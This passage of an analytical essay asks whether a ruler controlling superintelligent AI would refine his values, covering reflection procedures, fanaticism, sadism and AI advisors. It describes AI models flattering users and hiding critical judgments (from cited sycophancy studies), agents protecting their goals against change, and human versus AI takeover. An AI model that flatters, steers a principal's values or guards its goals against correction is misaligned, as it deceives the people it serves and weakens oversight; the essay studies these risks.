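| Closed borders make his people richer | Could go | Could go | Could go |
| Everyone must speak the national language | Could go | Could go if he wants it only for unity | Could go if he can bear to lose it |
| He should rule | Could go | Could go if someone else would serve the nation better | Stays unless he agrees to step down |
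| His nation comes first | Could go | Stays | Stays unless he accepts the conclusion |

Open debate is the only one of the three in which Marek could lose his nationalism without first agreeing to give it up. It is also the riskiest, because he might end up believing something worse, such as that nobody's interests matter.

Advice on how to achieve a ruler's goals could change more than it seems to. If Marek rules for the nation's sake, his AI could honestly tell him to resign, though he might prevent this by putting his own position beyond question too. The AI could also broaden the definition of the nation to include emigrants' grandchildren, then their spouses, and eventually most of humanity. But an intent-aligned AI wouldn't do this, because Marek didn't mean the nation in that sense.

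A simulated future self would at least tell Marek that he would eventually stop being a nationalist, which might unsettle him, but he might not understand the reasons. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal, and warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Most people would want a veto over such a being, but Marek could use the same veto against a future self who had merely concluded that foreigners matter as much as his compatriots.

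If Marek asks which procedure would be best for the nation, he will probably choose advice on means, because it can make the nation richer and can't make him care less about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in their essay for Forethought that politicians choose advisors in much the same way. Marek would need some other motive to choose open debate, such as curiosity or a wish to do whatever is good, even if that turns out not to be nationalism.

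### Small steps and final vetoes

If Marek approves changes to his values one at a time, he might end up with values he would have rejected at the start. Suppose he cares as much about one compatriot as about 100 foreigners. His AI gives him a series of arguments, each of which persuades him to reduce that number by a tenth, first to 90 and then to 81. None of these changes seems drastic, but after 44 of them he would care roughly equally about a foreigner and a compatriot.

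If Marek had seen this result at the start, he would have vetoed it. He approves each step because his values have already changed by the time he considers it. When he hears the thirtieth argument, he values a compatriot at fewer than five foreigners, so lowering the number further sacrifices little that he still cares about. A veto on the final result would have to come from Marek as he was at the start, when he valued a compatriot at 100 foreigners.

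The same process could make him worse. If he took 44 steps in the opposite direction, he would value one compatriot at about 10,000 foreigners, and he would have approved every change. His approval at each step therefore doesn't show that he is improving. A final veto would stop him from becoming much crueller, but also from becoming fairer.

Marek's AI could probably tell him before the first step where the series would lead, and if he asked, he might refuse to begin. So small steps are likely to avoid his veto only if he doesn't ask, or if he trusts the process more than his present values. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would trust their better-informed selves that much.

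### Why protect the goals you have now?

Marek has a reason to look ahead, which is to protect his present goals. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would have it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives his example of a book-loving agent that has to guard against an arsonist who might talk it into burning books. The motive applies only to final goals, meaning things the agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will readily change its plans for achieving those goals, so Marek can open the borders and still be a nationalist.

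There are exceptions, and several involve other agents. Omohundro mentions that an agent might deter its enemies by adopting a desire for revenge and letting them see it, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others would trust it enough to make a deal. Häggström's paperclip maker might change its goal if a more powerful AI kidnapped it and ordered it to. A ruler with secure power has no enemies to deter, doesn't need anyone's trust and can't be coerced. So the security that Herd expects to improve him also removes some of the reasons he might otherwise have for changing his goals.

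Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals at all. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will stop wanting to unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic replies that Marian made her mistake earlier, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she was making sure she wouldn't get one.

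The critic's reply seems right for anyone who, like Marek, cares now about what happens later. He wants his nation to flourish for the next million years, whether or not he goes on wanting it to. The paper's claim is also limited, since Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that a pure egoist might want to remain one. So Marek may still protect his nationalism, even if it isn't irrational for him to let it go.

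Human beings are less consistent than these imaginary agents. Carlsmith points out that nobody's goals are written down in a part of the brain where they could be read and copied. Marek would have to work out what his nationalism consisted of before he could preserve it. People also sometimes knowingly choose to change their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who may not like children now but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. A ruler might similarly choose to care about foreigners if he thought this would make his life better.

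### Would a secure ruler tie his own hands?

Herd's guess that a secure ruler would keep the freedom to change his mind seems reasonable for someone who is unsure of himself or likes to keep his options open. Someone who has spent his life acquiring power might be especially reluctant to be bound forever by his own earlier decisions.

People value the freedom to change their minds less if they think they would only use it to make a mistake. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay by MacAskill, suggests that people may eventually be able to choose exactly what to believe and want. A religious zealot might then make his faith permanent, and a political extremist might make his loyalty irrevocable to show his devotion. A ruler with secure power has nobody to impress, so Herd's argument works better against the extremist than against the zealot, who isn't trying to impress anyone.

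A ruler could also bind himself without meaning to. MacAskill describes preferences that include a desire to keep them, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and wanting to go on obeying him. A ruler who adopted such a preference might never feel that he had given anything up. Temporary measures can last, too. MacAskill imagines leaders who are confident of staying in power for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Marek might forbid criticism of the nation for ten years while he restored order, and by the end have nobody around him who wanted to criticise it.

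Herd's argument can also count against good procedures. If Marek dislikes limiting his future choices, he will be reluctant to make his nationalism permanent, but he will also be reluctant to promise to wait a century before settling the galaxies, or never to silence his critics.

### Safeguards he might accept

The simplest safeguard is to delay anything irreversible. Suppose that Marek plans to settle every reachable galaxy with his compatriots alone, and his AI suggests a century of open debate first. Let *p* be the chance, in his own estimation, that the plan is a mistake, and *q* the chance that the debate would reveal the mistake if there were one. Let *c* be the cost of waiting, as a share of what is at stake. If acting on a mistake would lose him everything at stake, he should wait when:

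*p* × *q* > *c*

Say *q* is 50% and *c* is 0.1%. Marek should then wait if he thinks there is more than a 0.2% chance he is wrong. Almost anyone with a little humility would then accept the delay.

But Marek may also worry that clever opponents will talk him out of a plan that was right all along. If *r* is the chance of that happening when the plan is right, and it would cost him just as much, he should wait only when:

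*p* × *q* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If *r* is just 5%, he now has to think there is more than about a 9% chance that he is wrong. He could reduce *r* by banning persuasive tricks or by taking time to recover after each debate. A delay with no debate would remove this worry but make him less likely to discover a mistake.

Another safeguard is to run several procedures in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and each with a different starting point or method. If nearly all of Marek's simulations reached the same conclusion, he would know that it didn't depend on which book he read first. But he could use them to find an excuse for what he already wanted. Even if only 1% of the simulations favoured nationalism, he would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one among 300. To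 prevent this, he would have to decide how to count the results before seeing them, and not start again if he disliked the answer.

All the simulations might also share a mistake because they began as Marek. He could learn more by including some that began as foreigners. If they too concluded that his nation should come first, that would be much better evidence than a thousand copies of himself concluding it. He would still have to decide whom to include and how much weight to give each, which are among the free parameters that neither facts nor logic can settle.

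Outside critics could raise objections that Marek would never think of. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, and that a dictator doesn't have to face any. Marek could invite critics, but they would be of little use if he could punish them for saying something he disliked. He would also have to leave some people's minds unaltered. MacAskill expects that a future dictator could design his subjects to approve of him, in which case their enthusiasm would be no evidence that he was right.

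Marek could cancel any of these safeguards unless he gave up the power to do so. MacAskill describes how a government could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would build an AI whose goal was to uphold the constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of the original AI to check that later versions still had that goal. Marek could use a similar AI to enforce a delay or protect his critics, even against his own orders. But if he wrote the rules badly, he couldn't correct them. He could limit this risk by having the rules expire after a century, though he would then be free to do whatever he had originally wanted.

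Marek will decline all this if he is certain that he is right. In the calculation about delay, *p* is then zero, so any loss from waiting is too great. Bostrom points out that information has no practical value to someone if it will never affect his decisions, and a ruler who is certain would see simulation results and critics' opinions this way. He might even give something up to avoid them, because if he is right, they can change his mind only by misleading him. The calculation depends on how likely Marek thinks he is to be wrong, so he could be badly mistaken and still see no reason to wait.

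However, a ruler who is certain of his values may be less certain that he will keep them. So he might refuse to wait a day before sending out the ships, but gladly wait a thousand years before allowing any change to his own mind.

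## Would cruelty, hatred and fanaticism survive reflection?

A ruler who never changes his mind does little harm if he started out kind. But the sort of person who takes over the world may be unusually unkind. He may enjoy other people's suffering or think they deserve it. If so, he could still want to hurt them after he has everything he needs.

### Who takes over the world?

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely than average to have "dark triad" personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He also thinks people are more likely than AIs to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, which is one reason he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

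Like Habryka and Herd, Davidson allows that such people might behave better once they were secure and rich. David Althaus, who has written about malevolent and fanatical rulers, is less sure that abundance would calm people. He thinks people could compete for status more as scarcity declines, and not everyone can have the highest status, however rich they all are.

A little arithmetic shows how much the selection of rulers could matter. If a share *b* of people are sadists, and sadists are *k* times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the share of sadists among rulers is:

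*kb*/(*kb* + 1 − *b*)

Herd guesses that sadists make up 1% of people in general and up to 10% of those who win power. The 10% figure would make *k* about 11, meaning sadists would be about 11 times as likely as other people to win power. If they were only twice as likely, about 2% of rulers would be sadists, rising to about a third if they were 50 times as likely.

Nobody has a good estimate of *k*. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) points out that Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot seem to have had these traits to a high degree. But none of them took a personality test, and they are famous because they were so destructive, so they tell us little about rulers in general. The paper also suggests that fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. AI could also make it possible to seize power with very little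 bloodshed, which would make more people willing to try. And someone who already ran a government or a leading AI company might need to seize little additional power.

### Fanatics and their certainty

A fanatic can do terrible things without being cruel by temperament. Althaus and his co-authors list three features of fanaticism: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They count it as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One commenter objects that the Mongols killed huge numbers of people without thinking their enemies evil, because they just wanted an empire. The reply is that a pure conqueror has no particular reason to torture anyone forever once he has won, or to refuse to reflect.

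Of the three marks, certainty does the most to prevent reflection. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who isn't sure of his beliefs could still change his mind, but a real fanatic thinks he already has the truth from God, the Party or the Leader. Even CEV might not help, because the person he wishes he were may be more devout. He also has a lot to lose by finding out he was wrong. For example, if a theocratic leader in 2040 had overseen the torture and execution of thousands, accepting the truth would mean seeing his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities.

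The paper suggests that some fanatics might still accept an open inquiry if they expected it to prove them right, but adds that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe.

The essay's estimate of 500 million to a billion fanatics worldwide is based mainly on support for ideological violence. In the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka calls the estimate absurd, because hardly any of those people could be as closed-minded as the fanatic the essay describes. Most followers of such movements do seem to mellow or leave when the people around them change. This is less reassuring about a ruler, who chooses the people around him and could stop them from changing.

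Habryka also expects that hardly anyone whose mind is intact would, on reflection, prefer to hold false beliefs about important things, and admits that optimism would be harder to defend if many people did. The fanaticism essay cites the World Values Survey, in which more than half of respondents in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30% of Americans said they would stick with their own religious beliefs in such a conflict. These people presumably think their religion is true, so they aren't choosing to be wrong, but they are rejecting one of the main ways to find out whether they are.

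### Hell without God

A fanatic might still want to punish people after losing the beliefs that first made him want to. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, worries about zealots who want there to be people burning in hell. If such a man wants this only because God does, he should stop wanting it when he learns that there is no God. But Ruthenis thinks that hell may have become part of the man's idea of a just world. He would then still want a hell, and he would have a superintelligence that could build one. Another commenter adds that a ruler with this much power is practically a god himself. If he already believes that a god may send people to hell, he could do so without changing his views.

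Hatred of a group could outlast its reasons in the same way. After decades of hating the Jews, the imagined Hitler might still want them to suffer when he learns that they weren't to blame.

Someone can also still feel the urge to punish but reject it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, which Althaus and his co-authors quote. Sapolsky insists that he would never want to act on it, and they attribute this to his knowledge of the causes of human behaviour. A ruler with the same knowledge might still order torture.

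### A survey about eternal punishment

The fanaticism essay reports an online survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, which included a question close to Ruthenis's. Its analysis covers the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves.

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that they would, if they could, "create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the world should have such a system. Respondents also chose how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, from "Not at all" to "Forever". A separate question was "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable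 pain forever?"

The table shows the share of people who agreed with each statement, chose "Forever" and answered at least 1%, or roughly 80 million people.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there is none | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

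If people meant what they said, a sizeable minority's wish for hell doesn't depend on believing that hell exists. That wish doesn't follow religion in any simple way either. Britain and China both have atheist or agnostic majorities, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia both have Muslim majorities, yet each pair is split between the columns. People who wanted hell to be created also tended to score higher on sadism and on questions about fanaticism, but the correlations were modest (about 0.25 to 0.37).

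The survey is weak evidence about what people really want. Its respondents were paid volunteers from online platforms, who earn more per hour if they click through quickly. They may also only have been expressing their dislike of evil people. The British and American respondents came mainly from one platform and the others from another, which may explain some of the difference between countries. In Pakistan, only 13% of the sample met the conditions for inclusion.

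The Pakistani answers also suggest that much of the support is shallow. Of those included, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever" when asked about duration, and only 10.5% went on to say that at least 1% of people deserved it. About four-fifths of the apparent support disappeared after two more questions. Some of that was probably carelessness, but a century of thought might remove much of the rest. A ruler might not wait that long, however. According to the paper, a powerful enough AI could make carrying out a preference as quick as answering a survey.

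### People who enjoy cruelty

A sadist doesn't need any false beliefs to want people to suffer. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes people who dislike their own malevolent urges, and would remove them if they could, from people who endorse those urges and see empathy as weakness. Nobody knows how many people are in each group. A ruler who could use AI to edit his own mind could remove urges he disliked, but if he endorsed them, he could remove his remaining sympathy instead.

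A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* thinks that sadists mostly want a feeling. People stop watching a film when they no longer enjoy it, but parents keep looking after their children even when it's miserable. The commenter suspects that lording power over others is more like watching a film, in which case an AI could give a sadist the feeling without a victim. Habryka doubts that this works, because the same reasoning would make every wish a wish for the pleasure of having it granted, and most people wouldn't accept the pleasure alone. A sadist might insist that his victims really suffer, just as a parent wants a child who is really happy.

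### How much room would hatred need?

Habryka also argues that the future could be good overall even if a ruler's hatred lasted forever. The ruler could keep thousands of enemies on Earth and torture them for eternity while the rest of the universe flourished. For the suffering to outweigh that good, he would have to create enormous numbers of new people to torture, which Habryka thinks very few people would want to do.

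One commenter thinks this picture makes hatred look too reasonable. A ruler obsessed with Bob might hurt him as much as possible, feel no better, and start making copies of him because that was the only way left to hurt him more. Habryka calls this a dysfunctional loop that people wouldn't endorse if they thought about it. The commenter replies that the ruler would realise that giving up his hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and would lock the hatred in to prevent that.

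Cruelty might also grow as more space becomes available. Another commenter on the same essay thinks that people who love torture could find depth and beauty in it, and would want to spread it beyond one planet, just as artists want to see new art made. Habryka agrees that such people would be much more dangerous, but thinks they are extremely rare, even among dictators, and puts the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3%. Ruthenis is more worried about the many people who enjoy dominating others, since terrorising people gives a different thrill from winning their admiration. Habryka expects a ruler like that to keep some victims nearby but not to keep wanting more.

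A fanatic might want far more, since Althaus and his co-authors think moral aims are harder to satisfy than selfish ones. If a ruler believes that 1% of people deserve hell, the number he wants to punish grows with the population. He would also be hard to buy off. A selfish ruler might agree to run his AIs in a way that caused less suffering if someone compensated him for the lost efficiency, but a ruler who values the suffering would be giving up part of what he wanted.

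Some people don't accept that the flourishing elsewhere could make up for Bob. One commenter would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible. Habryka answers such views by arguing that almost everyone would accept a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Another commenter replies that this assumes both that an eternity of torture is just many tenths of a second added together and that one person's happiness can make up for another's pain.

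### Why a few terrible rulers could outweigh the rest

Anyone who does weigh suffering against happiness has to consider how bad the worst rulers could be as well as how rare they are. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler wants suffering for its own sake, and *f* the share of all resources he would spend on it. Suppose he would use the rest well, and that a unit spent on suffering does *s* times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. If a future that uses everything well is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0, the average is:

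1 − *p* × *f* × (1 + *s*)

Suppose *p* is Habryka's 3% and *s* is 100. If the ruler tortures only Bob, *f* is close to zero and the average hardly changes. If he spends 1% of the universe on suffering, the average falls to about 0.97. If he spends all of it on suffering, the average is about −2, far worse than an empty universe, even though 97 out of 100 rulers would have created a paradise.

With *p* at 3% and *f* at 100%, the average becomes negative once *s* is above about 32. But if the other rulers achieved only a tenth of what was possible, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think quite likely, the same few rulers would have less good to outweigh, so *s* would only have to be a little over 3.

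A few past atrocities similarly caused most of the deaths. The fanaticism essay counts 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68%. Studying a typical episode would miss most of the killing, and asking only what a typical ruler would do with the universe could likewise miss most of the harm. Habryka may be right to be more than 90% confident that a future under Putin would be better than nothing, but whether it would be better on average depends on how bad the remaining possibilities are.

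## Would AI advisors correct the rulers or flatter them?

A ruler who hates a group because of a false belief about it might stop if someone told him the truth. People have usually been afraid to correct rulers, but Herd expects a truthful superintelligence to do it. Whether it would correct them depends on how many of human advisors' reasons for flattering rulers would also apply to an AI.

### The Ryazan miracle

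The Soviet promise to triple meat production, which Herd uses as an example of bad information, began with a request from above. In December 1958, the Communist Party in the Ryazan region pledged to produce 75,000 tons of meat the next year, about one and a half times the official plan. According to Gorlizki's *Scandal in Riazan* (2013), Aleksei Larionov, the region's party chief, phoned Khrushchev with the news, and three days later one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000 tons, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov agreed, *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page, and Khrushchev visited in February to say how pleased he was.

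By October, the region didn't have enough cattle. Larionov called in the district secretaries and asked each in turn, in front of everyone, whether they would meet the target. The first few said yes, so the rest did too, and nobody asked them how. When a finance official raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. In December, the region announced that it had produced 150,000 tons. It had really produced 60,000, and its collective farms were almost 350 million rubles in debt. Larionov killed himself the following September, just before he was due to be dismissed.

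Khrushchev wanted meat and had nothing to gain from false statistics. But he had made it clear what he hoped to hear, and the officials below him had a lot to lose by disappointing him.

Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar farming region whose chief also bullied his subordinates, hoping to lead the country in meat production. Officials in Kirov cheated much less. Gorlizki thinks this was because they didn't know one another as well, so they were less willing to risk lying for one another. Most of Larionov's circle had worked with him for over a decade.

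### Why advisors agree with the boss

Advisors can become flatterers without anyone threatening them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in an ordinary firm. A boss wants an employee to work hard at finding something out. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate earns more by moving his answer towards it. The boss could make him more honest by no longer tying his pay to his answers, but then the employee would have less reason to work hard.

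A simplified version shows how much the truth might suffer. Suppose an advisor believes that the true figure is *s* and knows that the ruler believes it is *b*. There is a chance *q* that the truth will come out, in which case the ruler will penalise the advisor by the square of his distance from the truth. Otherwise, the ruler will penalise him by the square of his distance from *b*. The advisor does best to report:

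*r* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

In Ryazan, *s* was 60,000 tons and *b* was 150,000. An advisor who thought the truth had a 90% chance of coming out would report 69,000 tons, but one who thought it had a 10% chance would report 141,000.

Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, similarly find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the boss already has a strong opinion and little information arrives later. Moral advice to a ruler fits this description well. He probably has a strong opinion about whether he is a good man, and no later measurement will show whether he was right. If *q* is zero, the advisor repeats the ruler's opinion.

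Flattery also seems to work in practice. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) describes earlier studies in which managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were much more likely to be recommended for another company's board.

Even an advisor who doesn't care about his career may distort his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an advisor who wants almost the same things as his boss, but is more eager than the boss to see some project chosen rather than none. He recommends the project that looks better, even when another would be better for both of them. Similarly, an advisor who wants a ruler to free some political prisoners might recommend the most sympathetic ones, although others have suffered more, because he fears that the ruler would otherwise free nobody.

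### Which of these reasons would an AI have?

An AI advisor has no family to protect or pension to lose, and it could count the cattle by satellite instead of asking the district secretaries. It could therefore remove much of the fear, ambition and ignorance that led to the Ryazan fraud.

But developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which puts the raters in the position of Prendergast's boss. When they can't check an answer, they may reward the one they already agree with. A model trained this way could learn to flatter without any ambitions. An AI with an aim of its own, such as making the ruler kinder, would also have a reason to pander to him.

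Ratings may not be the only cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in SmolLM3, a small open model, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. At one early stage, the model validated 4.7% of the people the forum had blamed. This rose to 62% after training on example conversations, then fell to about 52% after training on preferences between answers. Most of this model's flattery therefore came from imitating examples. Larger models may differ, but a developer who fixed only the ratings might leave much of the problem in place.

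A ruler could ask several AIs to check one another. But copies of the same model would probably share its habits, including any tendency to flatter, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their advice was good.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit quarrels in which voters had blamed the user. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, including lying about when a document was sent and copying a supervisor's signature onto other work.

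To test how flattery affects people, the researchers then had 800 Americans each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI made either flattering or more critical. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In two other experiments, which used imaginary conflicts, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

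Participants thought the flattering answers were better and trusted the AI more for giving them. Telling people whether a human or an AI had written the advice made no significant difference, but flattery affected them more when they saw the advisor as objective. A ruler who believed his superintelligence was perfectly objective might therefore be especially easy to mislead.

These experiments compared two kinds of AI, and they suggest that a critical advisor could make people more willing to apologise than a flattering one does. But they only measured what people said they would do straight after a single conversation, and nobody has tested how a hundred years of advice from either kind would affect someone.

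Most of the 11 models are now old, but newer ones still flatter people. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four newer models 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side. They counted how often a model told both people that they weren't in the wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface, but in 43% through the public chat service. Across all the study's measures, though, the public versions generally flattered more. How much a model flatters can evidently depend a good deal on its setup, which a ruler's staff would control.

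Greater intelligence may not stop AI advisors from flattering rulers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models to judge people's behaviour, then had them reply to those people directly. Models that had judged someone to be in the wrong often left this out of their reply. They could already reach the critical judgment, so making them better judges wouldn't necessarily make them tell the user.

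### Can an AI talk someone out of a false belief?

AI models can change people's minds when instructed to. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and hadn't risen back two months later.

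*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Between 36% and 42% of the change in people's political opinions remained after a month. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

So an AI that argued with a ruler could probably weaken his false beliefs about a group he hated. It could also strengthen them if he, or whoever trained it, wanted that. The conspiracy theorists had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a ruler can end the conversation when he stops enjoying it.

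A ruler's values may be harder to change than his factual beliefs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people might not care about, or even believe, the correct answers to moral questions if AIs worked them out, because people rarely defer to experts on such matters. Partly for this reason, the essay recommends letting reflective AIs make most of the important decisions themselves. A ruler who wanted to keep his power would be unlikely to agree to this.

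### Advice that nobody can check

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but this doesn't show that they will soon be excellent at ethics, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A program can confirm that a proof is correct, so developers can reward a model for finding one without relying on anybody's opinion. In the simple model of the advisor, *q* is close to one for mathematics. This kind of training can make a model very good at mathematics without teaching it to judge questions that no program can check.

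Developers have no such check for moral questions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* tested seven models, which disagreed about whether users had done wrong, even when the models weren't replying to the users themselves. The models can't all have been right, but no program can determine which were.

Models could still turn out to be good at ethics, because they have read far more moral argument than any person could. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they already give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a ruler would probably pick the ones he agreed with.

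A ruler could check some of the advice. If his AI said a policy would prevent a famine, he could look at the harvest. He could also describe the same dispute from both sides, as Klem and Peters did, and see whether the AI contradicted itself. Neither check would expose an advisor that had its facts right but was consistently wrong about what mattered.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber is hopeful about AI advice but lists reasons for doubt, including flattery, the biases of the companies that build the advisors, and the difficulty of checking the advice. Goldhaber imagines that everyone has a truthful advisor and that the advisors share methods of reasoning, so people can trust one another's conclusions. But a ruler with the only superintelligence would have no other to compare it with.

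### Would the ruler ask for flattery?

Herd accepts that today's AI is highly sycophantic and expects this to continue for a while. But an AI needs to be very good at telling truth from fantasy to outwit everyone else in the world, so Herd doubts that a superintelligence would flatter its ruler unless he asked it to. People can usually deceive themselves because they don't notice they are doing it, but a ruler who ordered his AI to soften its criticism would remember giving the order. Herd also thinks that people who seize power would see such an order as weakness.

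cousin_it thinks that rulers would ask for exactly this, because they have always wanted yes-men and would refuse to use an AI that second-guessed them. With a flattering AI, a ruler could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. cousin_it's evidence is the US government's dispute with Anthropic. Early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

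The dispute shows that a government can dislike an AI that refuses its orders. It is weaker evidence that rulers want to be lied to, because the restrictions concerned what the AI would do, not how frank it should be. A ruler who wants an obedient AI can also want accurate information from it. Khrushchev, for example, would have been better off with the true figure for meat.

However, rulers who want accurate maps may still not want accurate criticism of themselves. Herd concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead leaders to tell their AIs to be sycophantic. A leader could also surround himself with flattering humans and never ask the AI what it thought of him.

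A ruler might also get flattery without quite asking for it. He could tell his AI to be brief, then to stop lecturing him, then not to mention the prison camps at dinner. Each order might be reasonable, and none tells the AI to deceive him. But after a few years, the AI might hardly ever raise the camps. If he lived for thousands of years, he might forget giving these orders and take the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

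### An honest advisor still chooses what to say

Even an AI that never lied or flattered would influence what its ruler came to value. Suppose he wants to build an observatory on an island where 5,000 people live. One advisor begins by reminding him that he once promised the islanders they could stay, while another begins with how much astronomers would learn. Both statements are true, and he might act on whichever he hears first, particularly if he is in a hurry.

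The ruler could tell the AI to mention everything relevant, but it couldn't list every fact about the island, so it would still have to decide which ones were relevant. The islanders' memories of their grandparents' graves might seem important to one advisor and sentimental to another.

One reader of Herd and cousin_it's debate thinks that today's AIs argue rather like the people who built them, and might keep pointing out a ruler's contradictions until he agreed to check on the rest of humanity. The kind of advisor Herd has in mind could therefore partly explain why Herd expects rulers to settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism. The advisor's influence might benefit the ruler's subjects if its values were good, but the ruler's reflection would then be evidence about the AI's values as much as his own.

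Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also says Claude should have good values of its own and be honest with people even when they won't like what they hear. But it says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people.

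The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models not to flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. They count selective emphasis as steering, which would rule out the crudest version of the island problem, although even a model that tries to be even-handed has to choose where to start.

If AI models always followed rules against helping anyone seize power, nobody could use them to take over the world. A ruler who had taken over would probably have an AI that somebody had trained differently, or had stolen and retrained. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. The ruler could drop the rule about power and keep one about honesty, since he would still need accurate information. He would have less reason to keep an advisor that disagreed with him about right and wrong.

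## How do people's values change, and how much of it is due to reflection?

An honest advisor can give a ruler reasons to change his values, but the ruler may not act on them. Sociologists who survey the same people for years find that most adults' values hardly change. Societies' values change much more, but often for reasons that wouldn't affect rulers who never die and whom nobody can pressure.

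### How much adults change

Someone who answers a survey question differently two years later may have changed her mind, but she may also have misread the question or been in a bad mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, told these apart by studying people who had answered three times. Suppose a woman says yes and then no. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably say no the third time too. If one of the answers was a blip, her first answer is as good a guide to the third as her second. They therefore predicted everyone's third answer from the other two:

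third answer = *a* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *a* is a constant, *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If *φ* is 0.5, there is no sign that anyone has changed permanently. The closer it is to 1, the more the changes last.

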